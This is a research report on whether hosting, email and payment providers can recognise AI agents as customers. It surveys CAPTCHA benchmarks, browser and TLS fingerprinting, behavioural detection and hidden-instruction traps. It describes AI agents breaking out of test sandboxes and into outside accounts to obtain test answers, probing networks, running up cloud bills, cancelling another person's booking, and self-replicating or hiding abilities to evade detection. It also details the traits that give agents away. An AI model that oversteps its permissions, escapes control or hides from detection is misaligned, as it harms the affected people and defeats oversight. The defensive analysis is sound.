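# Recognising AI agents as customers: bot detection, CAPTCHAs and signed requests

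## What a provider sees when an AI runs an account

Providers are businesses that sell services over the internet, such as hosting firms, email services, payment companies and online shops. They know most of their customers only through an account. For most of the web's history, they could assume that a person ran each account, perhaps with the help of a few scripts, and they used bot detection to keep out crude software that opened accounts in bulk. The most familiar tool is the CAPTCHA, an automated test meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. AI agents have weakened the assumption that a person runs each account. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a browser, to carry out tasks over many steps, which can include opening, using and paying for an account. It is not yet clear whether providers can recognise such customers without asking for identity documents.

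Suppose an AI agent rents a small server from a hosting firm. It registers an email address with another company so the host can send it invoices. It pays the bill on time each month, and nobody complains about the server.

Cloudflare (2026), which sells hosting and network services, announced in April that agents can now open an account, start a paid subscription, register a domain name and get an API token, the secret string that lets software use the account. A person has to accept the terms of service and may have to approve a step or add a payment card, but the agent can do the rest.

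### From sign-up to payment

If the agent signs up through an ordinary web page, the provider receives roughly what any visitor would send: a network address, a description of the browser and operating system, and the contents of the form. Scripts on the page can also record mouse movements and the timing of keystrokes. The provider can combine these traits into a fingerprint that identifies a kind of client. Much of the fingerprint depends on the agent's harness, the software around the model that shows it the page and turns its decisions into clicks and keystrokes. The provider can also check that the email address works, and the agent passes this check because it reads the inbox.

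When an agent uses Cloudflare's own channel, the provider instead has a record of a named person and a known route. The user has already signed in to Stripe, a payment company, which attests to the user's identity. Cloudflare then opens an account for the user and returns credentials that the agent can use. *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents* (Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque) describes a later offer that gives the provider no sign-up to observe. Any agent can put a program online with a single command. The program runs for 60 minutes, and the account disappears unless somebody claims it in that time.

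A correct password, a stored cookie or a valid token shows that the caller controls the account. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, points out that some agents work inside the user's own browser or phone, so the service may receive the same cookies, account identity and device signals as it would from the person. A valid session therefore doesn't prove that a human performed the action. It is even weaker evidence on a hosting account, because developers have always run servers with scripts and hosts expect software to log in.

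Daily use of an account produces the most detailed records. A hosting company can see which machines the customer orders, how heavily they are used and where their traffic goes. An email company can see how much mail the account sends and at what hours.

InfoQ (2026) reported a case from May 2026 in which a man gave an agent full access to his account at Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and a deadline to scan DN42, a hobbyist network made up mostly of small servers. The agent ordered five large machines with 48 processors each, plus supporting services, then repeatedly reapplied its own template, which multiplied the whole set. The expensive orders came from a real customer's account with valid credentials, and a careless person with a faulty script could have left the same trail.

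The second incident did trigger security alerts. According to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*, the firewall of Alibaba's cloud service flagged a burst of security violations from servers on which researchers were training an agent called ROME. The alerts covered both attempts to probe the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The firewall successfully detected the misconduct, but a human intruder or ordinary malware could have triggered the same alerts, and nothing in them indicated that a language model was responsible.

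Payment comes last. A card payment gives the provider a billing name and a bank's approval. Under the arrangement between Stripe and Cloudflare, the agent never holds the card number. Stripe passes a payment token to the provider and by default limits the agent to $100 a month with any one provider. Cryptocurrency gives the provider much less information, because controlling a wallet requires a cryptographic key but no verified identity. A card charge can also alert the cardholder to a problem, a safeguard that is missing when an agent pays from its own wallet. In the DN42 case, the account's owner noticed the problem a day later, when his card was charged $6,531.30 (AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894).

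### Three customers who may look alike

Three quite different customers could be renting the server.

- **A declared agent working for a user.** It tells the provider that it is software and who its operator is, the operator being the company or person that runs the agent's software, as distinct from the user who gives it a task. An agent that arrives at Cloudflare through Stripe comes close to this.
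- **An undeclared agent working for a user.** The errand may be identical and just as legitimate, but the agent drives a browser and gives no sign of being software. Its user may never have thought about the matter.
- **A rogue AI.** This is an AI system acting outside the control of any person or organisation responsible for it. It might rent the server to run a copy of itself, or to store files.

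Even a perfect software detector would flag both the undeclared agent and the rogue AI, and the provider would still not know which it had. A declaration does not fully settle the question either, because a rogue AI that has obtained someone's credentials can use the channel built for declared agents. Loosemore similarly points out that today's bot defences can detect suspicious or unusually heavy traffic but cannot establish whether a legitimate customer asked the software to act.

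A provider that closes every account flagged as run by software turns away paying customers whom firms like Cloudflare are courting, but if it leaves them all open, detection does nothing to stop a rogue AI. The most defensible use of a flag seems to be as a reason to investigate the account's conduct or who is paying for it. How well that works depends on the detector's error rates, how many providers have to search, and how few rogue AI customers there are to find.

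"Knowing the customer" covers three separate checks. Identification establishes which customer a caller claims to be, authentication tests that claim, for instance with a password, and authorisation determines what that customer may do. The Indian Express' *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026) describes a booking system with inadequate authorisation controls. Andrew Bird, who works on AI at an Australian firm, had an agent book his gym classes. When Bird, fourth on a waiting list, asked whether he could move up, the agent removed the person in first position, and it could not put that person back when he told it to. Even if a detector had flagged the caller as software, the system would still have lacked a rule to stop one member cancelling another's place.

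Authorisation gets harder when an agent acquires a tool. In *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) imagine an agent that is allowed to spend twenty dollars on one isolated, read-only server. The payment, amount, order and receipt all pass their checks, but the agent receives an administrator's credential with access to outside networks. Zhu and Wang propose quarantining every acquired resource until a separate check establishes what it can do. This protects operators who install such a check around their own agents. A rogue AI has no operator to install one, so the supplier would have to do the checking.

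### Why it matters who the supplier serves

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control as scenarios in which advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. It lists earning or seizing money and computing resources without human help among the abilities researchers should assess. This ability matters because an AI system needs hardware to run on. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), which tests whether models can copy themselves from machine to machine, notes that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and a great deal of hardware. A rogue AI of that size would have to buy or steal computing power.

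Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, work through the buying case in stages. An agent becomes self-funding when its expected revenue covers its costs:

$$E[R] \geq C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}$$

The terms on the right are the costs of running the model, of outside tools, of servers, of transaction fees and of failed attempts. Even a solvent agent of this kind has a weak point, because it lives on a particular host or behind an account that depends on someone's identity, and the host can switch it off however much money it has. The agent escapes this by copying itself to other hosts. Its lineage then persists once new copies appear faster than others can remove them:

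$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

Any plan to cut off a rogue AI's computing power assumes that hosts can recognise the accounts it uses. If every host were willing to refuse a rogue AI but could identify only one copy in ten, the other nine would remain paying customers.

In July 2026, according to OpenAI (2026), models undergoing a test of their hacking ability got out of an environment with no direct internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. They also used four accounts on four other services, after finding login credentials exposed in public. They used one account as a relay and another for storage, and only read from the other two. They also used public web tools that required no break-in, such as sites for pasting text. One of the firms involved was Modal Labs, which rents out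 computing power. Its technology chief told Reuters, in The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agent compromised an account at a second tech firm*, that a customer had published an access point through which anyone on the internet could run code, and that Modal's own platform was never compromised. That is probably a fair defence, but Modal's systems still served the agent while working as designed.

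RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, separately tests the skills a model would need to replicate itself. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud company and passing the know-your-customer checks used by financial services. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. They did best at the early steps, getting money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. The tasks are simplified, and the institute warns that success on them does not guarantee success in the real world. Still, models first learned the steps that involve becoming a company's customer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) shows the same pattern in two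 older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, which already scored high on obtaining computing power and unevenly on the rest.

That February report also judged that the systems of the day could not combine such abilities in sequence and in real environments. The July break-in has made much of that judgement out of date. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was more accurate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and asked whether they could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones but could not make them highly robust, and it expected the robustness to increase substantially within months. Agents may take longer to become able to earn money legitimately. Qu and colleagues cite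 a test in which leading agents completed 2.5% of freelance projects to a professional standard, though that figure dates from 2025 and several generations of models have appeared since. The models in the July incident used other people's accounts, so they did not need an income.

### Why look for a check that needs no documents

Asking customers for identification does not reliably show a provider whether an AI is running an account. Many accounts require no identification, and Cloudflare's 60-minute accounts do not even require a sign-up. Where a provider does ask, a document shows at most that a certain person exists and that somebody presented it on the day the account opened. People lend and sell documents, and thieves steal them. An AI that takes over an existing account also inherits whatever checks its owner passed, so requiring passports at every sign-up would not have kept the July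 models out of the four accounts they used. If an undeclared agent were doing a legitimate task, the documents would be genuine but still would not show who was operating the account.

People who work on the problem have proposed four approaches. Some want harder tests of being human to replace the CAPTCHAs that models can now solve. Others would detect agents by the traces their software leaves and how they behave on a page. A third group would have agents sign their requests cryptographically, so that honest operators can show which requests are theirs. A fourth group would largely stop trying to tell humans from machines, and would instead verify that a person stands behind an account or limit what any account can do, whoever runs it.

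## The case for harder tests of being human

The CAPTCHA is the oldest way of telling people from software without asking for documents. Luis von Ahn and colleagues set out the founding idea in 2003, which was to build the test on a problem that no computer could yet solve (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *ACAPTCHA*). A CAPTCHA works as long as websites can find problems that people solve easily but computers can't.

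People who favour harder tests think CAPTCHAs are still a sound idea but need newer puzzles. They argue that providers should test the visual tasks at which models still do worse than people. If this worked, it would suit providers well, because any site can show a puzzle to any visitor without prior registration or help from the agent's operator.

### What each kind of CAPTCHA tests

The first CAPTCHAs asked visitors to type out a string of distorted letters, which worked as long as character-recognition software could not read them. In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe how neural networks became better than people at reading the letters and websites then switched to pictures.

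Image grids test whether the visitor can recognise objects. Google's reCAPTCHA is by far the most widely used service of this kind, and *Robot Visions* (Sivakorn and Gottlieb, 2026) describes its two formats. In one, the visitor sees nine separate pictures and picks those that show a given object, such as a fire hydrant. In the other, a single photograph is divided into sixteen squares, so the visitor must also judge which squares the object extends into.

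In a slider test, the visitor drags a piece until it fits a gap. Placing the piece correctly takes eyesight and a steady pointer, and the site can also record the drag and check whether it looks like a hand moving a mouse. In a logic puzzle, which firms such as Arkose Labs sell, the visitor follows an instruction to rotate an object or match icons.

Two further kinds of test don't rely on anything a person can do better than a machine. Invisible scoring, as in the third version of reCAPTCHA, shows no puzzle. Google's software watches the visitor's behaviour in the background and returns a score between 0.0 (highly suspicious) and 1.0 (very likely human), and each site chooses its own threshold. The score measures how ordinary the visitor looks. reCAPTCHA's second version also considers reputation, so somebody signed in to a well-established Google account may get through without seeing a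 picture. An agent working inside that person's browser would presumably benefit from the same reputation. Visual puzzles still matter because sites fall back on them when the score is inconclusive.

Proof of work requires the visitor's device to finish a calculation before the site accepts the request. This takes almost no computing for one customer but a lot for somebody sending millions of requests. Passing shows that a machine used some computing time, but Xu and colleagues point out that a ten-line script can do such calculations, so it doesn't show what sort of visitor is present.

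### How far the old puzzles have fallen

Attacks on CAPTCHAs predate general-purpose agents. Sivakorn and Gottlieb cite a purpose-built program that solved 70.78% of reCAPTCHA's image challenges in 2016. General-purpose agents need no separate attack program, because the agent filling in the sign-up form can also deal with the puzzle when it appears.

In 2025, AI agents were still much worse than people at solving CAPTCHAs. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) assembled 225 puzzles of 20 modern kinds. People solved 93.3% of them, while the best agent, which used OpenAI's o3 model, solved 40.0%.

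Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*, a test of reCAPTCHA's second version from the same year, was less encouraging for defenders. It describes 75 trials on Google's own demonstration page, in which the company told each agent to try up to five challenges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got through in 60% of its trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56%, and GPT-5, which often ran out of time, in 28%. Success depended heavily on the format. The three models solved between 22.7% and 56.3% of single challenges with a fixed grid of nine pictures, but each solved less than 2% of those with a sixteen-square photograph. Roundtable is building a rival way of proving that a visitor is human, so it gains if CAPTCHAs look weak, but its figures are lower than those that followed. *COGNITION*, a study from December 2025, found a similar spread, with puzzles staying hard for models when they required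 exact positions or counting in a cluttered picture.

By February 2026, AI models could solve the logic puzzles too. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro solved every instance of an older puzzle that involved picking out animals. On "Bingo", in which the visitor swaps two pictures to complete a row, models succeeded 80 to 90% of the time.

The most informative measurements of that year's first half come from Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, published in June. The name stands for "Humanity's Last Line of Verification". They built ten families of CAPTCHA, including text, sliders, jigsaws and picture sequences, and ran eight models on them under several conditions. First the puzzle stood alone on a clean page. Then the researchers surrounded it with irrelevant or misleading web content, and separately they made five of the families harder. For eight families they also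 added a stricter rule, under which a right answer counts only if the recorded clicks and drags form a valid way of reaching it:

$$\text{pass} = [\text{answer correct}] \times [\text{action trace valid}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so a visitor must meet both conditions to pass. The four strongest models scored as follows, in per cent.

| Model | Clean page | Cluttered page | Harder variants (five families) | Clean page (the eight families with trace rules) | Valid trace required (same eight) |
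|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0 | 79.2 | 62.0 | 88.0 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8 | 65.8 | 24.0 | 71.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 37.0 | 65.8 | 26.3 |
| Grok-4 | 58.2 | 48.8 | 9.0 | 51.0 | 11.3 |

Clutter reduced the models' success only modestly, and it did not affect GPT-5.4 at all. The trace rule, which checks how the slider is dragged, was a serious obstacle. Claude Opus 4.6 placed the slider correctly 98.25% of the time, but only 10% of its attempts passed once the drag also had to be valid. This is probably the best evidence that a CAPTCHA can still do something useful in 2026. It is odd evidence for harder puzzles, though, because the puzzle itself had not changed. The models failed a check on how they moved, which is closer to behavioural detection than to a test of what a visitor can do. Song and colleagues also wrote these rules for a simulator and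 do not claim to reproduce the bot detection that real services run. A provider would need to know how many human customers fail the same rules.

In September 2026 Sivakorn and Gottlieb reported that an automated system had passed 92.6% of 500 real reCAPTCHA sessions. GeeTest, which sells CAPTCHAs, writes that older designs such as distorted text and simple image selection no longer work in 2026.

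### The defenders' best case

Tests may still work if the defender keeps changing them, as hCaptcha (2026), one of the main suppliers, argued in February. The company runs many kinds of challenge at once, tracks how often software solves each one, and alters or withdraws a challenge when that rate rises. It expects small differences between human and machine perception to persist for years, even in models that match people on most benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). As evidence, it reports that total attack volume falls by 70 to 90% at sites that install its paid product, including sites that already had a firewall against bots.

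hCaptcha is selling that product, and it gives no breakdown of the figure. Even so, the figure is plausible. A puzzle raises the cost of every attempt, and people who attack in bulk are sensitive to cost. Some of the fall might have come anyway, since sites tend to buy protection when attacks are at their worst. The larger difficulty is that attack volume is the wrong measure for the problem in this report's title. A spammer who needs fifty thousand accounts may give up when each one becomes dearer, whereas a rogue AI looking for a server needs one account and can afford to be patient.

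A hard puzzle also can't stop a bot that never sees it. In October 2025, Roundtable (2025) compared its own product with hCaptcha's and found that hCaptcha showed the test bot a challenge 64.7% of the time. Roundtable counted each challenge as a success for hCaptcha, whether or not the bot could have solved it. The figure comes from a competitor, but hCaptcha itself advertises that most users of its paid versions see no puzzle, and showing fewer puzzles spares people effort while giving bots more chances to pass unchallenged.

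Researchers have meanwhile looked for new puzzles that target models' weakest skills. *Spatial CAPTCHA* (Kharlamova, He and colleagues, 2025) uses spatial reasoning. The test-taker must work out which cube a flat pattern folds into, what a scene looks like from another side, or how an object looks after it turns. A program generates unlimited new questions and computes the answers from the geometry of the scene, so no human has to label them. People scored about 90% or more, while the best of ten models, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 31.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 29.0%, compared with its 55.3% on reCAPTCHA questions.

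Those figures overstate the strength of the defence because the questions are multiple choice. Blind guessing is right 21.4% of the time, so a program that guesses and gets three tries, each at an unrelated question, will answer at least one correctly about half the time.

Liu and colleagues designed 27 families of interactive puzzle that produced the widest gap on record between people and AI models. Many of the puzzles require the visitor to follow motion, remember something that has left the screen, or drag a piece precisely. People solved 98.8% of them, taking 31 seconds on average. The best model, GPT-5.2 at its highest setting, solved 5.9%, and running it through the test cost $3,122. Some models needed between 16 and 77 minutes for one difficult puzzle. Liu and colleagues conclude that attacking such puzzles is ruinously expensive.

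Two features of the design help to explain the gap. Before the main test, the researchers tried each family on Gemini 3 Flash and kept it only if that model solved fewer than 30% of the samples and people solved more than 90%. This is a sensible way to build a defence, but it guarantees a large gap only for models of that generation. The choice of harness also mattered. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% in one harness and 4.4% in another. Both scores are tiny, but the test was evidently measuring the harness as well as the model.

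Even a 5.9% pass rate protects less than it seems to. If each attempt brings an unrelated puzzle and succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.059$, the chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is about 46%. Liu and colleagues recognise this and recommend limiting repeated attempts. Such limits work well if the site can recognise a returning visitor, but less well if the visitor comes back from a new address.

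### TuringSpace

The most recent large test appeared on 20 November 2026 in *TuringSpace*, by Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) from Meta and several universities. They start from the view that agents have largely solved conventional CAPTCHAs but still lag behind people on spatial puzzles. They also think earlier spatial tests measured this gap badly. Multiple choice lets a model guess, and several of the puzzles by Liu and colleagues depend on animation or timed clicks, which an agent cannot handle if it sees only still screenshots. A better harness might close that part of the gap without any improvement in the model.

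TuringSpace therefore puts every clue on the screen and sets no time limit. It has 125 tasks, 25 for each of five abilities. The visitor may have to say which objects are behind others, picture a sheet of paper after it has been folded and hole-punched, straighten a crooked photograph, plan a series of moves that avoids a dead end, or follow objects through a sequence of frames. The agent looks at the page and clicks and drags as a person would. Each task is a program that generates a new puzzle on demand, with its solution and an automatic check of the result. An AI, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the programs, and the researchers reviewed them and played every task.

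Each model made 375 attempts, covering three versions of each task. People solved 94.1% and took 33.1 seconds per task. GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 65.3% and Gemini 4 Argon 57.9%. Kimi K3, the best open-weight model, solved 32.0%. People and models differ more in reliability than in average score. People solved all three versions of a task 84.8% of the time, compared with 58.4% for GPT-6 Astra.

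Those scores come from a medium setting for how long the model reasons before it acts. The researchers also repeated one version of every task at each available setting. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 67.2% at the lowest setting to 83.2% at the highest, and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5's rose from 29.6% to 74.4%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score barely changed. The gap between people and the best model is therefore about eleven points if the agent's operator pays for more reasoning.

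The human figure is also questionable. It comes from three of the paper's authors, all AI researchers. They had not helped build or review the tasks, and only their first answer counted, but they don't represent a hosting company's customers. Most customers would presumably do worse, since they would be less practised and less interested. If so, the real gap is smaller than the published one.

The gap between models and people is already small on some abilities. In tasks that require folding, turning or cutting an object in the mind, GPT-6 Astra scored 85.3% and people scored 92.0%. The best model of October 2025 did little better than guessing on a test of similar abilities. The two tests use different puzzles, so the comparison is loose, but models have clearly improved. They remain clearly behind people at following a scene over time, so a defender choosing a puzzle today would test that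 ability. GPT-6 Astra solved 52.0% of those tasks and people solved 94.7%.

The argument that harder tests make automated solving too expensive has weakened even faster. At the medium setting, GPT-6 Astra used an average of 319 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning per attempt, which is unlikely to be prohibitively expensive.

The researchers told every model that the user had authorised it to solve the puzzles, and they prepared a further reply for models that stopped to ask. Gemini 4 Argon still refused on a handful of attempts. This matters for providers who particularly want to stop rogue AI, because a CAPTCHA may turn away a well-behaved agent that could have solved it while a rogue one carries on.

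### Unlimited puzzles are also unlimited lessons

All the new designs have the advantage that a program can generate as many puzzles as a site needs, so an attacker cannot memorise the answers. But because the program also produces the solutions, it can supply just as many examples for training a model to solve the puzzles.

Ding and colleagues tested this on their own tasks by training Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that had solved 1.6% of TuringSpace, on 55,000 solved examples. These came from the same task programs as the test puzzles, but the test puzzles and their images were kept separate. The model's score rose to 33.1%, slightly above Kimi K3, a model more than 250 times its size. Other groups have found the same with more conventional puzzles. *CaptchaArena* (2026) describes a small model whose score rose from 11.4% to 70.5% over 20 kinds of CAPTCHA. Three commercial models scored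 between 49.4% and 69.2%, and people scored 94.1%. In *MirrorCAPTCHA*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected the CAPTCHAs in use on 2,095 websites and sorted them into 18 kinds. Their small model, trained on synthetic puzzles, beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 9.4 points on a score weighted towards the kinds an agent would meet most often.

The *CaptchaArena* result also shows that a low score can be misleading. The untrained model scored 56.6% on the four kinds of puzzle that submit themselves, but almost nothing on the sixteen that require the visitor to press a button at the end, because it mostly failed to press it. Anyone who took the 11.4% as a measure of how hard the puzzles were would have greatly overestimated how long they would last.

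Defenders can reasonably reply that although attackers can train on a published generator, hCaptcha does not publish its generators and replaces puzzles when they weaken. TuringSpace offers some support for this. Agents that other groups had trained to solve ordinary CAPTCHAs solved almost none of its spatial tasks, so a really new kind of puzzle seems to force attackers to start over.

The case for harder tests depends mainly on how long the reset lasts, and two things suggest that the intervals are getting shorter. First, skill at spatial puzzles carried over to ordinary ones. The small model trained only on TuringSpace improved from 56.4% to 73.6% on one set of conventional CAPTCHAs and from 26.9% to 36.9% on Open CaptchaWorld. Second, developers have reasons unrelated to CAPTCHAs to improve spatial reasoning. The same training made the model better at judging distances in videos of real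 rooms and at pointing to where a robot should grasp an object. Every maker of robots and computer-using agents wants models to reason better about space, so a defence that relies on this weakness will work only if much of the industry fails to fix it.

Even a CAPTCHA that no AI could solve would prove only that a person solved it, not who runs the account. *COGNITION* notes that commercial solving services, known as CAPTCHA farms, combine models with human labour. An AI with a little money could pay a person to solve the puzzle and then use the account alone for years.

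### Who fails a harder test

A provider could make its test stricter by, for example, asking for three unrelated puzzles in a row. On the TuringSpace averages, GPT-6 Astra would then pass about 41% of the time instead of 74%. But people would pass only 83% of the time, so the provider would turn away one human customer in six to stop slightly more than half of the agents. If it instead allowed a second try at a single puzzle, nearly everyone would get in, including GPT-6 Astra about 93% of the time. Providers did not face this choice when the gap between people and machines was 98.8% against 5.9%. These estimates for repeated puzzles treat each puzzle as independent, which is only roughly true.

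Disabled people are more likely to be among the sixth who fail. A blind customer cannot rotate a drawn cube, and somebody with a tremor may be unable to drag a jigsaw piece to within a few pixels. *Towards Scalable Web Accessibility Audit with MLLMs as Copilots* (2025) sorts CAPTCHAs into 17 types and checks them against the international accessibility guidelines for websites. It identifies recognising objects or abstract concepts, which most of the puzzles in this section require, as a possible barrier for people with cognitive disabilities. The newest designs are likely to be worse, because they deliberately demand memory, attention to motion and fine control of the pointer all at once.

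Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CAPTCHAs may burden disabled people disproportionately and suggest offering alternatives, such as puzzles in another medium. But an agent can request the alternative too, so a site with a very hard visual puzzle and an easier audio puzzle is about as secure as the audio puzzle.

The headline human scores also don't measure how large the burden is. Three researchers supplied the human score for TuringSpace, and Liu and colleagues describe their own human study as small. *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026), which proposes a check based on a thermal image instead of a puzzle, used a more relevant sample, in which 20 of the 50 volunteers who compared it with reCAPTCHA were visually impaired. A provider that adopted a spatial puzzle because of a 94% or 98% human pass rate would be guessing about the customers most likely to fail it.

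Customers who can solve the puzzle may decide not to. Roundtable cites a Stanford finding that image CAPTCHAs can make 15% of visitors leave a page. Roundtable has an interest in the figure, which it quotes against a competitor, but half a minute of mental paper-folding is still a lot to ask of someone buying a domain name.

### A test that only an AI can pass

If machines now do many things better than people, a site could turn the test round and set a task that only an AI can manage. Xu and colleagues built such a test in March 2026 and called it aCAPTCHA. The visitor reads a dense technical story of about 500 words, answers a question about it, and does this three times, with later questions depending on earlier parts. The time limit $\tau$ for each round sits between the two kinds of reader:

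$$T_{\text{AI}} \ll \tau \ll T_{\text{human}}$$

The time limit $\tau$ was 15 seconds. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 took a median of 7.1 seconds per round. People would need at least about 148 seconds, according to a simulation based on published reading and typing speeds. No human times were measured, but the gap is so wide that this hardly matters.

The result for agents is weaker than it first appears. The researchers count 18 of 20 sessions as passes because the agent stayed within the time limit. But some sessions ended early because the agent gave a wrong answer, and only 47 rounds are on record, when 18 complete sessions of three rounds each would need 54. The test clearly shuts out unaided humans, but it also shuts out a fair number of real agents.

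Xu and colleagues designed the test for places that want to admit only AI agents, such as Moltbook, a social network for AI systems. It makes sense there because everyone who takes it wants to pass. A hosting company looking for hidden AI customers, however, is trying to catch AIs that want to fail. An AI posing as a human can wait sixteen seconds before it answers, or answer wrongly, and its result will look exactly like a person's. Passing would be strong evidence that a visitor is an AI, but only an AI that does not mind being recognised will pass.

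An ordinary CAPTCHA can stop an AI posing as a human because the AI may lack the ability needed to pass. But the AI can defeat the reverse test by hiding an ability it has, however difficult the test is. To detect an AI that is hiding, a provider needs a trait that the AI can't help showing.

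## The case for detecting agents by software traces and behaviour

Every visitor to a website reveals something about its software without being asked. People who favour detection argue that an AI agent leaves a different fingerprint from a person, because it often runs on a different kind of machine, controls the browser through a harness and doesn't move a mouse by hand. Detecting these differences doesn't require the agent to cooperate or human customers to solve a challenge.

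Checking software traces suits a provider looking for hidden AI customers better than a test does. An AI can fail a test on purpose, but few agents try to control the order in which their software lists its encryption methods.

### What a server learns, in order

The first trace a provider receives is the visitor's network address, which it can look up to see whether it belongs to a home broadband company, a mobile network or a data centre. People mostly browse from homes, offices and phones, while many agents run on rented servers. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) found that 88% of the addresses behind ChatGPT Agent's visits belonged to hosting companies, compared with none of those behind human visits. But two other cloud services, Browser Use and Skyvern, sent their agents' traffic through residential proxies, which are home internet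 connections that somebody rents out, and hosting companies owned at most 2% of their addresses. Conversely, a person who uses a VPN (a service that relays traffic) may appear to be in a data centre.

Next comes the opening message of the encrypted connection. Most sites encrypt their traffic with a protocol called TLS. To start, the visitor's software sends an unencrypted greeting, the Client Hello, which lists the encryption methods it supports (cipher suites) and the optional features it wants (extensions). Chrome, Firefox and the various programming libraries each compose this list in their own way. JA4 is a widely used scheme that condenses the greeting into a short string, so that a provider can compare one visitor with another. ChatGPT Agent's greeting produced this fingerprint:

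`t13d2812h2_a01be8c064b6_ef4b9b248d72`

The first block is readable. The connection uses the transport protocol TCP (`t`) and TLS version 1.3 (`13`). The greeting includes the requested domain (`d`), offers 28 cipher suites and 12 extensions, and requests version 2 of HTTP, the web's request protocol (`h2`). The other two blocks are shortened digests of the cipher and extension lists. JA4 sorts the lists first because Chrome shuffles its extensions and would otherwise look like a new program on every visit.

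Ordinary Chrome on the researchers' laptops offered 15 cipher suites and 16 extensions, so ChatGPT Agent was easy to pick out. Fayolle and colleagues suspect that the agent offers a long list of ciphers so that it can connect to old websites. But an agent that runs inside ordinary Chrome sends the same greeting as Chrome. The greeting also depends on the computer. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) saw two agents put one family of ciphers first and four put another first, which they attribute to whether the machine has encryption hardware.

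Once the connection is open, each request carries headers, short lines that give the browser's name and version, the user's preferred languages and the purpose of the request. Automated browsers often run without a visible window, and some therefore give the name "HeadlessChrome". In the tests by Kang and colleagues, agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sent that name with every request and never sent a language preference, which a person's browser normally includes.

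Headers can also contradict each other. AutoGen, an open-source agent framework from Microsoft, mostly identified its browser as Edge in one header and headless Chrome in another. Browser Use included the headless label in one header but not in another, and 89% of its requests combined headers in ways that no real browser does. For example, a request for a picture embedded in a page might be marked as coming from no page.

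When a page loads, a script can read browser properties such as screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. A person's computer has usually accumulated fonts and settings over years of use, whereas a cloud agent's browser runs on a virtual machine that an engineer configured once and copied. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) found in *FP-Agent* that ChatGPT Agent always reported 13 processor cores, a 1280 by 960 pixel screen and a single font, Calibri. Fayolle and colleagues separately recorded the same core count and screen size, so these values are unlikely to be a product of either team's test setup.

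The last layer is behaviour, such as typing. The students observed by Wang and colleagues left an average of 120 milliseconds between keystrokes and held each key for 97. Browser Use left 5 milliseconds between keystrokes and held each key for 10, while Manus, a cloud agent owned by Meta, left 1.4 and held for 53. The students' timing also varied far more than the agents', and the students often pressed the next key before releasing the last. Three of the seven agents pasted their text instead of typing. A fourth, Claude's browser extension, normally filled a field in one step, but left about half a millisecond between keys when the researchers told it to type.

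Agents also moved around the page differently. They scrolled in jumps. The pointer appeared at its target without crossing the screen because the harness sends the browser a click at that spot.

Most of these behaviours come from ordinary code. Wang and colleagues checked Skyvern's published code and found that it inserts all but the last 20 characters of a long text at once, then types the rest at intervals of 10 milliseconds, close to the 9.5 milliseconds they had measured. A different harness can produce different behaviour even with a model from the same company. Kang and colleagues tested Anthropic's computer-use model instead of its browser extension and did record mouse movement between clicks and text typed one character at a time.

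The earliest evidence is therefore easy to collect but fairly weak, and the best evidence takes longer. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, a classifier that used only behaviour kept improving for about three minutes, while one that also used browser properties levelled off after about one minute. The delay is a problem for a news site that wants to protect an article, but a hosting company can watch an account for months.

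Browser checks are less useful to a hosting company, because many of its customers sign up on a web page and then manage their servers through an API, an interface for programs. API requests don't load a page, so the company can't run a script to read the fonts or track the mouse. It can only examine the IP address, the TLS greeting and the HTTP headers, and an honest developer's script may produce the same ones as an agent.

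### Probes that provoke a reaction

A provider can also set traps. Many agents read a page's code, whether or not they also look at the page. A site can hide an instruction in the code where a person would not see it, and check whether the visitor follows it.

Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) tried this in an online survey, described in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*. Nine agent set-ups each completed the survey 40 times. The researchers told every agent to pose as a person, to ignore suspicious embedded instructions and never to paste text. One instruction, hidden in a box too small to display it, worked on every run of the five set-ups that used Nanobrowser, an open-source harness, but never on the four closed commercial agents.

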